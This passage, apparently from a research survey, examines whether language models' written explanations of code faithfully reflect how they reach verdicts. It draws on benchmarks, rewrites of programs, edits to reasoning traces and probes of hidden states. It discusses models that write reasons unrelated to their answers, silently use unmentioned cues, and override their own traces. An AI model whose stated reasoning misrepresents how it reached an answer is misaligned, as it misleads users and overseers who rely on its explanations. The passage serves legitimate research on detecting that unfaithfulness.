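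A model doesn't need to simulate 1,002 passes to get the long output. The first `01` adds 2 to the total, the next adds 4, the next 6, and so on, so the total after 501 pairs is 501 × 502 = 251,502. The checkpoint after 501 passes falls in the middle of a pair, so the model must take the total after 250 pairs, 62,750, and add 500 for the next 0. An explanation based on this pattern would be sound even if the same model got the checkpoint wrong. In general, a wrong state doesn't prove that the model reasoned badly about the output.

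The table gives the percentage of right answers, leaving out the few requests that got no response.

| Model and reasoning setting | Short run, output | Long run, output | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
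| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper doesn't report how often a model predicted the right output and the wrong state in the same case, but the totals give a minimum. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning correctly predicted 308 of the 400 long outputs and 254 of the states after the loop, so at least 54 of its correct outputs (18%) came with a wrong state. The minimum is 44% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and about two thirds for Qwen3.8.

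These shares still don't measure how often explanations are flawed. Each state question requires several values, and one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. The questions also show the model a modified program and require a structured format. Only one answer was kept per question, so for some mismatches the model may have answered differently on a second attempt.

Unlike *CoRE*'s probe scores, which range only from 63 to 68, the state scores vary widely between models. With high reasoning, they follow the same order as the long outputs. *CoRE*'s narrow range therefore looks more like a result of its questions than a limit shared by very different models.

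#### Longer runs

The short and long output questions use the same code, so they can be compared in pairs. In 2,397 pairs from the Python programs, switching to the longer input turned 528 right answers wrong and 147 wrong answers right, lowering accuracy by about 16 percentage points. Most of the 147 came from models with reasoning off. Those models were wrong so often that a few lucky changes are unsurprising. With high reasoning, the counts were 339 and 26.

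Each extra step may give the model another chance to make a mistake, but the longer inputs also send the program down different branches and produce larger numbers and longer answers. Chen, Bucur and colleagues didn't run a version that changes only the number of passes. After adjusting for question type and model, they found no clear sign that errors rise with the total amount of state a model has to track over a run. They also found no consistent link between errors and the number of branches in the code. By contrast, the models that Liu and colleagues tested on code from real projects did worse as the code got more complex.

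In a small follow-up, GPT-5.6 Sol received an invariant, a relation that stays true throughout the loop, for each of 12 hard programs. The authors had checked each invariant against the code. In 36 attempts, the model gave 24 correct outputs without the invariant and 26 with it. When it had to write its reasons first, it gave 24 either way. Some replies stated the invariant correctly but gave the wrong output because of an arithmetic error, a misread input or a copying mistake. The general argument in these replies is right and could still help a reader understand the program.

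### Programs spread over many files

*Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) uses code from whole repositories and similarly finds that models could often identify which lines run and still fail to work out the resulting values. Accuracy on program state averaged 25% for questions about one test and 33% for questions about several. Some wrong answers described what the code looked like it should do. In one example, a model assumed a property would hold, although the code replaced the state in a way that broke it.

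Someone debugging needs to know the program's values as well as its execution path. An explanation that names the right function and branch sounds convincing, so a reader may not notice that the value it gives at the end of the branch never occurred.

### Checking the states a model writes

Separate questions can't show whether a given explanation is flawed, so some researchers have the model write down the program's states in a fixed format before it answers. In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), the model lists each line it claims to execute with the values of the variables, and then the return value. One example is a function that adds 1 to its input, stores the result in `y` and returns `y * 2`. For the input 3, the model wrote that `y` is 4 and answered 8, so its trace matches the real run.

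With this format, a script can detect replies where only the explanation or only the verdict is wrong, which experts otherwise have to look for. For example, the model could have written that `y` is 7 and still answered 8, giving a flawed explanation with the right verdict, or written that `y` is 4 and answered 9, giving correct states with the wrong verdict. The explanation and the verdict come from the same reply, so the false value was clearly part of the explanation.

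Exact matching accepts a trace only if every value in it is right. A model that gets each line right 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, would produce a perfect 100-line trace only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). *CWM* (2025), the technical report for the CWM model, therefore also scores a trace state by state. It measures the share of states that match the real run exactly, and how many variable names and values are right within each state. These partial scores can distinguish a trace with one mistake near the end from one that is invented.

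Exact matching is a harsh standard. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) asks models to predict the full printed trace of a program, which can be up to 300 lines long, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 5.6% of the traces entirely right. The test was designed to be difficult. It uses the 75 programs in each of 14 languages on which some smaller models had done worst, so the score is weak evidence of how well models predict traces of ordinary code.

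*CodeRL+* (2025) uses a shorter form, in which the model gives the return value and the final value of every variable. An answer counts only if all of these are right. This is stricter than output prediction, but a single pass-or-fail score doesn't show whether a failed answer had the wrong output or had the right output and a wrong variable. The two kinds of failure could be counted separately without running the model again.

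Fixed formats may also change how well a model reasons. *CWM* compared the two styles on CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. The model predicted the output correctly about 94% of the time when it reasoned in ordinary language, and about 88% when it wrote a full trace that a script could check line by line. The ordinary reasoning was longer, at 1,164 tokens (the small pieces of text a model writes) against 497, which may account for some of the difference. A script can't check ordinary prose this way, so a reader has to find the first false step, as the annotators did by hand in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*.

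## Rewriting the program without changing what it does

A model that judges a program's correctness by what it does should give the same verdict after someone renames the program's variables. Renaming is a semantics-preserving change, meaning it leaves the program's behaviour the same. If the verdict changes, either something besides the behaviour influenced it or the model made a mistake on one of the versions. A script can run this test without expert readers or recorded traces, because the correct verdict is the same before and after the change.

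An unchanged verdict proves less. A model that has memorised the answer to a contest problem may repeat it however the code is written.

### Five rewrites of one function

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, whose experts labelled the LiveCodeBench explanations, also rewrote the programs in five ways. They illustrate the rewrites on a function that adds up the even numbers in a list. With clearer variable names, it looks like this:

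```python
def f(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
        else:
            total += 0
    return total
```

| Rewrite | Change to `f` |
|---|---|
| Renaming a variable | `total` becomes `uoWIfiQc` everywhere |
| Mirroring a comparison | `n % 2 == 0` becomes `0 == n % 2` |
| Swapping branches | the condition becomes `not n % 2 == 0`, and the two `total +=` lines trade places |
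| Turning `for` into `while` | a counter `i` steps through the list, with `n = numbers[i]` |
| Partly unrolling a loop | the last pass moves out of the loop and into a copy below it |

The last of these changes the code most. The unrolled function has a `while` loop that stops one item early, followed by a copy of the loop's body:

```python
def f(numbers):
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(numbers) - 1:
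        n = numbers[i]
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
        else:
            total += 0
        i += 1
    if i < len(numbers):
        n = numbers[i]
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
        else:
            total += 0
        i += 1
    return total
```

All six versions return 10 for `[4, 3, 6]`.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska created up to two new versions of each program for each rewrite and checked that the behaviour had not changed, which they define as giving the expected output on every test. Such checks are necessary, since Hort (2025) reports in *Semantic-preserving transformations as mutation operators* that 23 of 39 published "semantics-preserving" rewrites change what the code does. Passing the tests is enough for output prediction, because the model only has to predict the result for a tested input.

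### The renamed set in minPossibleSum

The paper's opening example is the function on which SemCoder was right and Qwen2.5-Coder ran a loop once too often. With its counter renamed `k`, the code is:

```python
def minPossibleSum(n, target):
    k = 1
    arr = {1}
    while len(arr) < n:
        k += 1
        if target - k not in arr:
            arr.add(k)
    return sum(arr)
```

With `n = 1` the right answer is 1, and Qwen2.5-Coder reached it after feedback. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska then renamed `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`. They report that both models failed to give the right output or a sound explanation, even after five rounds of feedback. The new name doesn't affect whether `1 < 1` is true, so in this example the models seem to depend on familiar-looking code.

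This evidence is weaker than it looks. SemCoder doesn't support a second turn, so it can't have had five rounds, and the paper doesn't print the failed replies. The wording of Qwen2.5-Coder's corrected reply to the original program is also in doubt. In the paper, the reply is that the loop does not run because `1 < 1` is false. In Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's slides from May 2025, it is that the loop "runs once" because `1 < 1` is false. If the slides have the original wording, the model reached the right answer with a contradictory explanation.

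### The collapse after loop unrolling

In the paper's current version, loop unrolling lowers the LiveCodeBench scores of the two strongest models, GPT-5.2 from 97.1% to 29.0% and Gemini-3 from 100.0% to 29.6%. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that such models "remain fragile" when a program's structure changes. Renaming, however, raises most models' scores, which is odd because it replaces meaningful names with random letters.

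The counting method may explain both results. The scores are shares of distinct programs, but the paper doesn't specify how it counts a program that has no unrolled version. Many programs may not have one, because some have no loop and some loops can't be unrolled by this recipe. The recipe fails on `minPossibleSum`, for example, because a pass through its loop doesn't always add a number to the set. With `n = 2` and `target = 3`, the function returns 4, but it would return 1 if the loop stopped when the set was one number short and a single copy of its body followed. A check against tests would reject that version.

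The sharp drop in scores on unrolled programs could be an artefact of how the scores were calculated. If programs without an unrolled version count as failures, no model can score above the share of programs that have one. Gemini-3's 29.6% is 142 of the 479 programs, and GPT-5.2's 29.0% is 139. If exactly 142 programs had an unrolled version, Gemini-3 got all of them right and GPT-5.2 got 98% of them right, close to their scores on the original code.

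The paper's first version, from 2025, tested only six small models, but its results help check this idea. The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench programs that each model got right. The "either" columns count a program as right if the model was right on the original or a rewritten version.

| Model | Original | Renamed | Either | Unrolled | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma | 38.6 | 34 | 51.8 | 32 | 42.0 |
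| GraniteCode | 34.0 | 34 | 43.2 | 27 | 34.7 |
| Llama3.2 | 41.1 | 35 | 56.6 | 33 | 43.4 |
| Mistral | 31.9 | 32 | 40.1 | 33 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.0 | 62 | 82.9 | 60 | 67.6 |
| SemCoder | 48.0 | 49 | 71.6 | 48 | 52.0 |

Unrolling lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's score by two points and didn't lower SemCoder's, so a seventy-point drop for Gemini-3 from the same rewrite would be strange. Scores of 60% and 48% are also impossible if the cap is near 30%, so the first version must have calculated scores differently, perhaps by dividing by the number of rewritten programs. Of the five rewrites, unrolling also adds the least to the "either" score for all six models, as expected if few programs had an unrolled version to try.

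The gains from renaming could come from the opposite problem. Nearly every program has a variable to rename, so most programs would have two renamed versions. If a program counts as solved when the model is right on either of them, the model gets two chances. Results in the paper's first version show how much extra chances can raise a score. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 62% on both the original and the renamed programs, but it was right on at least one version of 82.9% of the programs. The only gain from renaming in that version of the paper was one point, for SemCoder on LiveCodeBench.

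Both explanations are hypotheses, since the paper settles neither. Knowing how many programs have an unrolled version would be enough to test the first. Until Orvalho and Kwiatkowska publish that number, the figures of 29.0% and 29.6% are poor evidence that strong models fail on unrolled loops.

### Stable averages, unstable answers

The first version does contain good evidence of instability in small models. The clearest evidence comes from SemCoder, because it had one attempt per program and ran at temperature 0, which removes random sampling. Its average accuracy was 48% before renaming and 49% after, but on 23.6% of the programs it was wrong on the original and right on a renamed version. For the average to stay level, about as many answers must have gone from right to wrong. If each program had one renamed version, SemCoder switched between right and wrong on about 46% of the programs.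 If each had two, a single renaming still switched its result on at least 23%.

No rewrite lowered any of the six models' averages by more than 8 points on either LiveCodeBench or CRUXEval, so the models seem robust judging only by averages. Swapping the branches of an `if` was the most consistent problem for the two best models. On LiveCodeBench, it lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's score by 7 points and SemCoder's by 6.

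Orvalho and Kwiatkowska infer that the models' predictions follow the syntax of the code rather than its meaning. Another possibility is that the models were close to undecided on many programs, so any change to the text could change the answer. Comparing the effect of the rewrites with that of a trivial change, such as an extra blank line, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Answering for the familiar program

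Changing what a program does can show where a wrong answer comes from. Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, made one small edit to each program, such as turning a plus into a minus or a 1 into a 0. From the edited programs that ran without error and gave a different output, they chose, for each original, the one whose run covered the most similar lines. The edited program is then about as hard as the original.

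Binary search, one of the functions in their data, shows how this works:

```python
def binary_search(lst, value):
    left, right = 0, len(lst) - 1
    while left <= right:
        mid = left + (right - left) // 2
        if lst[mid] == value:
            return mid
        elif lst[mid] < value:
            left = mid + 1
        else:
            right = mid - 1
    return -1
```

Binary search for 5 in `[1, 3, 5]` returns its index, 2. If an edit changes `<=` to `<` in the loop condition, the loop stops before it checks the last position and the function returns -1. A model that still answers 2 gives the output of ordinary binary search, which Yang and colleagues call reversion. When measuring it, they left out programs that return `True` or `False`, because every wrong answer to those would look like reversion.

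They tested ten models on three kinds of program. The first kind was 112 common list functions written by GPT-4o, which resemble code the models have seen many times. The second was 100 list functions assembled at random from a small set of operations, which no model is likely to have seen. The third was solutions to LeetCode contest problems. The table gives results, in percent, for six of the models on the first two kinds.

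| Model | Common functions: original right | Edited right | Edited, reversion | Random functions: original right | Edited right | Edited, reversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 91.7 | 37.3 | 54.0 | 45.8 | 45.5 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99.6 | 73.4 | 26.1 | 85.7 | 87.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 80.1 | 16.0 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 0.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 100.0 | 95.7 | 3.0 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 0.1 |
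| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 0.6 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 98.5 | 0.0 |

On the common functions, most of the older models' errors were reversions, in which the model gave the output of the well-known function instead of the edited one. Bad arithmetic would have produced more varied wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B never made the opposite error of giving the edited function's output when shown the original. Reversions almost disappeared on the random functions, which have no familiar version to fall back on.

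The last three rows are reasoning models, and they rarely reverted. On LeetCode problems published after their training data ended, o3-mini never reverted, QwQ-32B reverted 3.3% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 1.5%. GPT-4o reverted on 8.6% of those problems, although it can't have memorised them. Yang and colleagues suggest the reason is that new contest solutions still contain common patterns.

In a second experiment, the models saw the original and edited programs together and had to pick the one they were more confident about, without knowing that either had been altered. The reasoning models picked the original, common function at least 95% of the time, and five of the other seven models did so more than 90% of the time. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B picked the edited program in only 3% of cases, and in 69% of those it still gave the answer for the original. The reasoning models could evidently tell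 which program was more common, but when they chose the edited one, they almost always answered correctly.

### Comments that contradict the code

Comments have no effect on what a Python program does, so adding a false one is also a semantics-preserving change. Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, tested 17 models on 1,279 questions from CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench with such additions. *TREAT* (2025), an evaluation framework that reuses the method, lists four kinds:

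- structural changes, which combine renamed variables, reformatted expressions and useless extra code
- comments that contradict the code
- print statements with the same sort of misleading message
- plausible but wrong hints about the expected output

The final *CodeCrash* paper reports that performance on output prediction fell by an average of 23.2% when models answered directly and 13.8% when they reasoned step by step first. In the paper's first version, the combined structural changes lowered performance by more than 14 percentage points, and the misleading text lowered it by more than 11. Some of the structural loss may come from the useless code, which gives a model more to read and more chances to make mistakes. The drop caused by misleading text is better evidence that models take answers from something other than the program's behaviour.

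Reasoning models had a different problem: they wrote two to three times as many tokens on the altered programs. QwQ-32B, which seldom reverted in Yang and colleagues' test, produced over 12,000 redundant tokens when the prompt contained a wrong hint.

### What a changed answer means for the explanation

When a model gives different answers for two equivalent programs, at least one answer is wrong, and the explanation for that answer can't be sound, though the other explanation may be. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's experts labelled only the explanations of the original programs, so their study doesn't measure how often the reasons changed along with the answer.

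Reversion could produce two different kinds of explanation. A model that answers 2 for the edited binary search may have traced the loop as if the condition were still `<=`. Its explanation would then be false but could faithfully describe how it got the answer. It may also have traced the loop correctly to -1 and then written 2, in which case its answer would contradict its reasoning. Yang and colleagues scored only the final answers, so their figures don't separate these cases.

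When a misleading comment leads a model to a wrong answer, the explanation must contain a false step or a contradiction, which a reader may notice. Most comments in real code are true, though, and if the model takes its answer from a true comment, its explanation may contain no such error.

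## Altering the reasoning text to see whether the answer changes

To test whether a model's written explanation helped produce its verdict on a program, a researcher can alter the explanation and leave the program unchanged. Rewriting the program shows what the verdict depends on, but not whether the explanation contributed to it. If the model used a step to reach its verdict, changing that step should change the verdict. If the verdict hardly ever changes, the written reasoning is weak evidence about the computation behind the verdict, according to *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers.

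### One wrong value in a four-line trace

Take this function:

```python
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    z = y * 2
    return z - 3
```

Suppose a model traces `f(3)` as follows:

1. `x` is 3.
2. `y` is 4.
3. `z` is 8.
4. The function returns 5.

The researcher changes the second line to "`y` is 7", deletes the last two lines and lets the model continue. A model that works from its written trace will write that `z` is 14 and that the function returns 11, which follows from the altered trace but is false of the program.

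If the model still answers 5, it may never have used the second line, since the code is in the prompt and `f(3)` is easy to work out directly. Or it may have used the line but corrected the mistake without saying so.

Reading the rest of the model's text helps. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, three-digit addition problems. They changed a digit in its reasoning, let it continue, and sorted the continuations into four types. The table shows what each type would look like in the trace of `f(3)` and how often it occurred in the addition problems, based on 60 continuations labelled by hand and 3,072 labelled by an LLM judge.

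| Type | Continuation after "`y` is 7" | By hand | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | "Wait, 3 + 1 is 4, so `z` is 8." Returns 5. | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through | "`z` is 14." Returns 11. | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery | "`z` is 7 × 2 − 6, which is 8." Returns 5. | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override | "`z` is 14." Returns 5. | 13.3% | 6.0% |

Recovery is the oddest of these. In one case the problem was 252 + 175, but the altered text had begun to add 500 to 252. The model then subtracted 325 and arrived at the correct answer, 427. Nobody would do the sum that way without already knowing the answer. Kang and colleagues count recovery and override as signs that the model was justifying an answer it already had, and the other two as signs of real reasoning. They acknowledge that an open correction is ambiguous, since the model may have spotted the error only because it conflicted with an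 answer it already had.

### Unused or repaired

A test that checks only the final answer would have counted most of those open corrections as evidence that the reasoning didn't matter. There are several better ways to test this.

If a model's answer stays the same after its reasoning is altered, the model may simply have been unable to follow the altered text. One way to rule this out is to ask for two answers, one that follows the altered reasoning and one worked out from scratch. Saffarini's *Decorative Chain-of-Thought* did this with eleven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, ranging from GPT-4.1-nano to Claude Opus 4.7. Each model got 30 problems and four kinds of planted error: wrong arithmetic, reversed logic, a swapped fact and a deleted step. In about a fifth of the trials, the error left the model's answer unchanged even though the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning on demand.

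By this second measure, 56.1% of the 1,320 trials counted as faithful. The newest models scored 67 to 69% and the smallest 35 to 42%.

Saffarini also asked the models whether the corrupted reasoning contained an error. They found it in 4.1% of cases with a hint and 1.5% without one. If models report the errors they notice, silent correction can't explain many of the unchanged answers. GPT-OSS-20B openly corrected most of its altered sums, but a wrong digit in a short addition is easy to see.

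None of this is evidence about code, so the one-fifth figure shouldn't be quoted as a rate for explanations of programs. Saffarini's abstract doesn't identify any of the 30 problems as a programming task, and the four kinds of error are general.

A more awkward problem is that altering the text may change how the model gets its answer. Kang and colleagues tested this by altering the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next, instead of the text. When they swapped in an altered value between layers 5 and 19, the model mostly gave the answer that value implied. With earlier or later swaps, it mostly kept its original answer. Their explanation is that the early layers check the text for inconsistencies and bypass a number that looks wrong. A step that the model normally relies on could then look unused when someone alters it. For example, "`y` is 7" right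 after "`x` is 3" is the sort of error that a model would catch.

### Edited traces of real functions

*Breaking the Chain* ran the test on code, using 788 items from CRUXEval. Because the traces have a fixed format, a script can change one variable's value and calculate the answer that the new trace implies. The study put a wrong value into each correct trace and replaced each wrong trace with a correct one. The model then answered again.

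The first two columns of results show how often the answer matched the trace before and after the edit, and the third shows how often it matched both times. The last column is the third divided by the first, which gives the share of initially matching answers that still matched after the edit.

| Model | Own trace (%) | Edited trace (%) | Both (%) | Survived the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 74 | 17 | 16 | 22 |
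| Qwen3 32B | 66 | 27 | 24 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60 | 47 | 43 | 72 |
| Qwen3 8B | 55 | 35 | 30 | 55 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 46 | 34 | 29 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 29 | 22 | 69 |

Of the models in the table, Qwen3 235B agreed with its own trace most often and with the edited trace least often, so it would look the most faithful if judged only by agreement with its own trace. The authors suggest that capable code models ignore the trace and compute the answer from the function and the input. That is plausible for functions this short, but ability can't be the only factor, since Llama 3.1 70B followed the edits far more often. The authors switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so the figures don't cover models that write long chains of thought.

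They also warned the models that someone might have altered the trace and told them to treat it as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". A model that had been silently repairing mistakes should then have stopped. Qwen3 8B stayed at 30% on the "both" measure, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 22% to 25%. This suggests that the models were not using the trace, rather than silently repairing it, although small models may also just ignore the instruction.

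In another version, the model passed its trace to a tool, which worked out the answer. For most models, the loss of agreement after an edit then almost disappeared. The paper interprets this across all its tasks as a sign that models had trouble deriving an answer from the intermediate text, and for code as a sign that they had been bypassing the trace. I would give this result less weight than the paper does, because copying an edited trace into a tool call doesn't show that the model would have used the trace to write its own answer.

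The edits that planted an error changed answers more often than the edits that repaired one. The opposite would seem more likely if models keep their answers after an edit because they have already worked out the right one, since a repaired trace agrees with the program. The difference may come from the choice of programs, because only traces that the model had got wrong could be repaired, and those probably belong to harder programs.

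A low score on planted errors is not a fault in every sense. A model that answers 5 after reading "`y` is 7" is right about `f(3)`, and a programmer who only wants the output would prefer it. But its trace is less useful as an account of where the answer came from.

### The line that states the answer

In the example above, the researcher deleted the last two lines of the trace. If "The function returns 5" had stayed in place, the model could have copied it.

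Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested how much a stated final answer affects models' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Corrupting the last third of a worked solution lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed only the sentence stating the final answer, the same corruption lowered it by 4 points. When the reasoning was correct but the last line gave a wrong answer, the accuracy of several 7-billion-parameter models fell to or near zero. Larger models were less affected. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, repeated the wrong answer 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so about 1% of the time.

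These are maths results, but a program trace usually ends with a return value, which could play the same role. Editing that line may change a small model's answer without showing that the model used any of the program states above it. Garcia recommends noting where the answer appears, corrupting every position in turn, and asking the question with no reasoning. The last check is important for short functions, because if a model can predict `f(3)` without a trace, it is unsurprising that its answer survives a damaged one.

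An unchanged answer can also hide a change in confidence. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupt one step, cut off everything after it, and measure the margin by which the model prefers the right answer to the best wrong one. Their score is the percentage of the margin that is lost:

score = (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin| × 100

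If corrupting the reasoning cuts the model's margin in favor of the right answer from 4 to 2, the score is 50, even though the model still rates the right answer as more likely. Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B both scored above 96 on GSM8K. Gemma 2 9B answered 99% of a set of logic puzzles correctly and scored −52.5, which means that corrupting its reasoning made it more confident in the right answer. DeepSeek-Coder is a model for code, but none of the three tasks involved running a program.

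### Testing only the right answers

Ye and colleagues kept only problems that the model had answered correctly, so that ordinary failures wouldn't affect the measurement. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) shows that this kind of filter can inflate the result.

Their main problems are chains of integer arithmetic in which each result feeds into later ones. Each problem comes in three conditions, and the model sees each one as a separate task:

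- In the factual condition, the model solves the original problem.
- In the causal condition, one intermediate value is different, and the answer should change accordingly.
- In the placebo condition, the wording differs but the meaning doesn't, and the answer should stay the same.

For `f(3)`, the causal version would set `y` to 7, making the correct answer 11, and a placebo version might rename `y`. A symbolic executor, a program that recalculates everything that depends on the change, supplies the correct answer for each version. The placebo guards against rewarding a model that changes its answer after any edit, but Pan and Pan used it to check the problems and don't report placebo scores for each model.

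GLM-5.3 solved 51.5% of 1,000 original problems. It gave the right changed answer on 50.7% of all the problems, but on 58.1% of those it had originally solved. A researcher who looked only at right answers would overstate the rate by 7.4 points. The size of the gap follows from a simple identity. Let C be 1 when the original answer is right and A be 1 when the model responds correctly to the change. Then:

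gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

On about 29.9% of problems, GLM-5.3 both solved the original (C) and responded correctly to the change (A). If A and C were independent, that would be 0.507 × 0.515, or 26.1%. The difference, 0.038, is the covariance, and dividing it by 0.515 gives 0.074. The model responded correctly to the change on about 58% of the problems it had solved and 43% of those it hadn't.

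Problem difficulty explains part of this gap. Problems with fewer operations are easier to solve both before and after a change, so keeping only the problems a model answered correctly favors them. The number of operations accounts for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap, and the rest has no established cause. All four models that made mistakes had a positive gap, from 1.6 to 7.4 points, but only two of the gaps were statistically significant on their own.

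The test gives the model a slightly different problem to solve from the start, rather than editing the model's own text, so a failure may simply be a miscalculation. Pan and Pan also counted missing and unreadable answers as failures, which made the gaps larger.

The same bias probably affects code, since longer program runs are harder to predict, but it is easier to avoid there. An interpreter can compute the result of an altered state even when the model's first answer was wrong. Filtering is still legitimate when the question is about right answers, as it was when experts read explanations of LiveCodeBench programs.

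### Cues that the model doesn't mention

A researcher can plant a cue in the prompt instead of altering the reasoning. For example, a small Llama model followed a hint in a maths question but never mentioned it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes such an answer as taking a shortcut from the prompt that bypasses the written steps.

Executable programs suit this test because running them gives the correct answer. Suppose `f` carries the comment `# f(3) returns 9`. If the model answers 5 without the comment and 9 with it, the comment changed the answer. If the explanation never mentions the comment, it leaves out something the model relied on. The misleading comments in the previous section lowered accuracy, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the models acknowledged them.

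A researcher can catch a model that copies a true comment by changing the input so that the comment becomes false. If `# returns 5` is true for `f(3)` and the call is changed to `f(4)`, which returns 7, a model that copies the comment will still answer 5. Pan and Pan planted cues in their arithmetic problems that stayed the same when a value changed. Their detector found no shortcut use under neutral wording and a 10% rate for GLM-5.3 under wording designed to provoke it. The detector can't identify a model that uses a correct cue without mentioning it, so models may still have done this under neutral wording.

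### Reading the answer from inside the network

Some researchers examine the model's hidden states instead of its text. They train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict a fact such as the program's output from the hidden states in one layer.

In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 24,300 short Python programs whose answers are single digits. Each prompt contains a program followed by the beginning of a comment that states its result, and the model has to supply the digit immediately, with no written reasoning. At each layer, the researchers used a probe to try to predict the correct digit from the hidden state. They also copied the hidden state into a prompt without the program and let the model's remaining layers produce an answer.

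The probe usually found the right answer first, so the answer was present before the rest of the network could use it. The average gap between the first layer where the probe was right and the first layer where both readings were right was 24% to 42% of the network's depth, depending on the model. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the gap was 10.7 of 28 layers.

"Before" here means earlier in the layers that produce a single token, not earlier in a chain of thought. The definition also creates part of the gap, because the second landmark requires the probe to be right as well, so it can never come first. In about a quarter of the samples, the copied state gave the right digit before the probe did.

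In 35.6% of the arithmetic programs, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reached a hidden state that both readings decoded correctly, but then gave a wrong digit. This resembles an explanation with correct reasons and a wrong verdict, except that it happens inside the network. Across all types of program, putting the earlier state back into a later layer fixed 47.8% of such failures. With nested function calls, the more common problem was that the model never got the answer into a usable form.

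The researchers also compared loops with the same updates written out line by line. The model reached a usable state and kept the right answer for 35.5% of the loops and 28.0% of the unrolled versions. This 7.5-point drop is much smaller than the seventy-point drop that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska reported for far stronger models.

#### The negative result on executed code

A probe can look successful because it detects a value printed in the prompt. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, therefore compare probes with a stricter baseline, the chance of guessing correctly among the candidate values already in the prompt. This baseline was about 31% in their tests on executed Python code.

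In one study, researchers ran published solutions to programming exercises, recorded a variable's final value, and used a probe to try to read that value from four code models. For three of the four, the probe did 2.8 to 3.7 times as well as guessing from the whole vocabulary of values. Against a stricter baseline, guessing only among the values in view, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.2, and the researchers could not rule out for any of the four models that the probe did no better than this baseline.

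A second test, on CRUXEval outputs, also found nothing, but it had little chance of finding anything. The plan called for at least 40 wrong answers per model, and each model gave only 7 to 12. Just before the model answered, the probe identified the function's input at 12.7 to 16 times the chance rate, but its output at only 2.7 to 5.1 times the chance rate.

The method did work on simpler programs that required the model to track one variable. When the model gave a wrong value, the probe recovered the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as the stricter baseline, but it never did better than the model's own scores for the candidate answers. The right value was often the model's second choice, so it was already visible in those scores.

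This objection applies to some of the results of Chen, Guo and colleagues. Their probes were most accurate on programs that only pass a value along, where the answer appears in the code, averaging 94.2%. On nested function calls, which require calculation, they averaged 63.3%. That is well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, though some digits are more common than others in the data.

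Even a perfect probe would not show whether the model uses the information the probe reads, as Ravulapalli and Chadha note about their own results. Neither study had the model write any reasoning before it answered, so neither tested how written explanations affect the answer. A digit that is readable in layer 10 shows that the network can make some progress without a written trace. Editing tests are needed to find out whether a trace would have changed the answer, and those done on code mainly use short functions and models with their reasoning mode switched off.

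## Code review: reasons and verdicts that disagree

A programmer who asks a model to review code wants to know whether the code meets its specification and, if not, what is wrong with it. The model gets the specification, usually a few sentences of English, and the code, which it can't run. It answers "yes" or "no" and gives reasons.

Reviews can fail in two ways. The model may describe a real bug and then declare it harmless, as in the invented review of `largest`, or it may reject correct code for a fault the code doesn't have. Suppose the specification of `isAcronym` promises that every word has at least one letter. In Python, `w[0]` does crash on an empty word, but a reviewer that rejects the function for this reason is wrong, because the specification rules out empty words.

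### Correct code, rejected

Models reject correct code much more often than they approve buggy code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, from March 2026, measured both errors on more than 700 Python tasks from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short functions, and QuixBugs, a set of 40 algorithms with known bugs. Each task had a correct and a buggy version, and five models judged every version under three prompts. Under the first prompt, the models had to give only a verdict. Under the second, they had to follow the verdict with a short reason. Under the third, they had to follow a "no" verdict with reasons and a corrected program.

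The table shows the percentage of correct programs that each model rejected.

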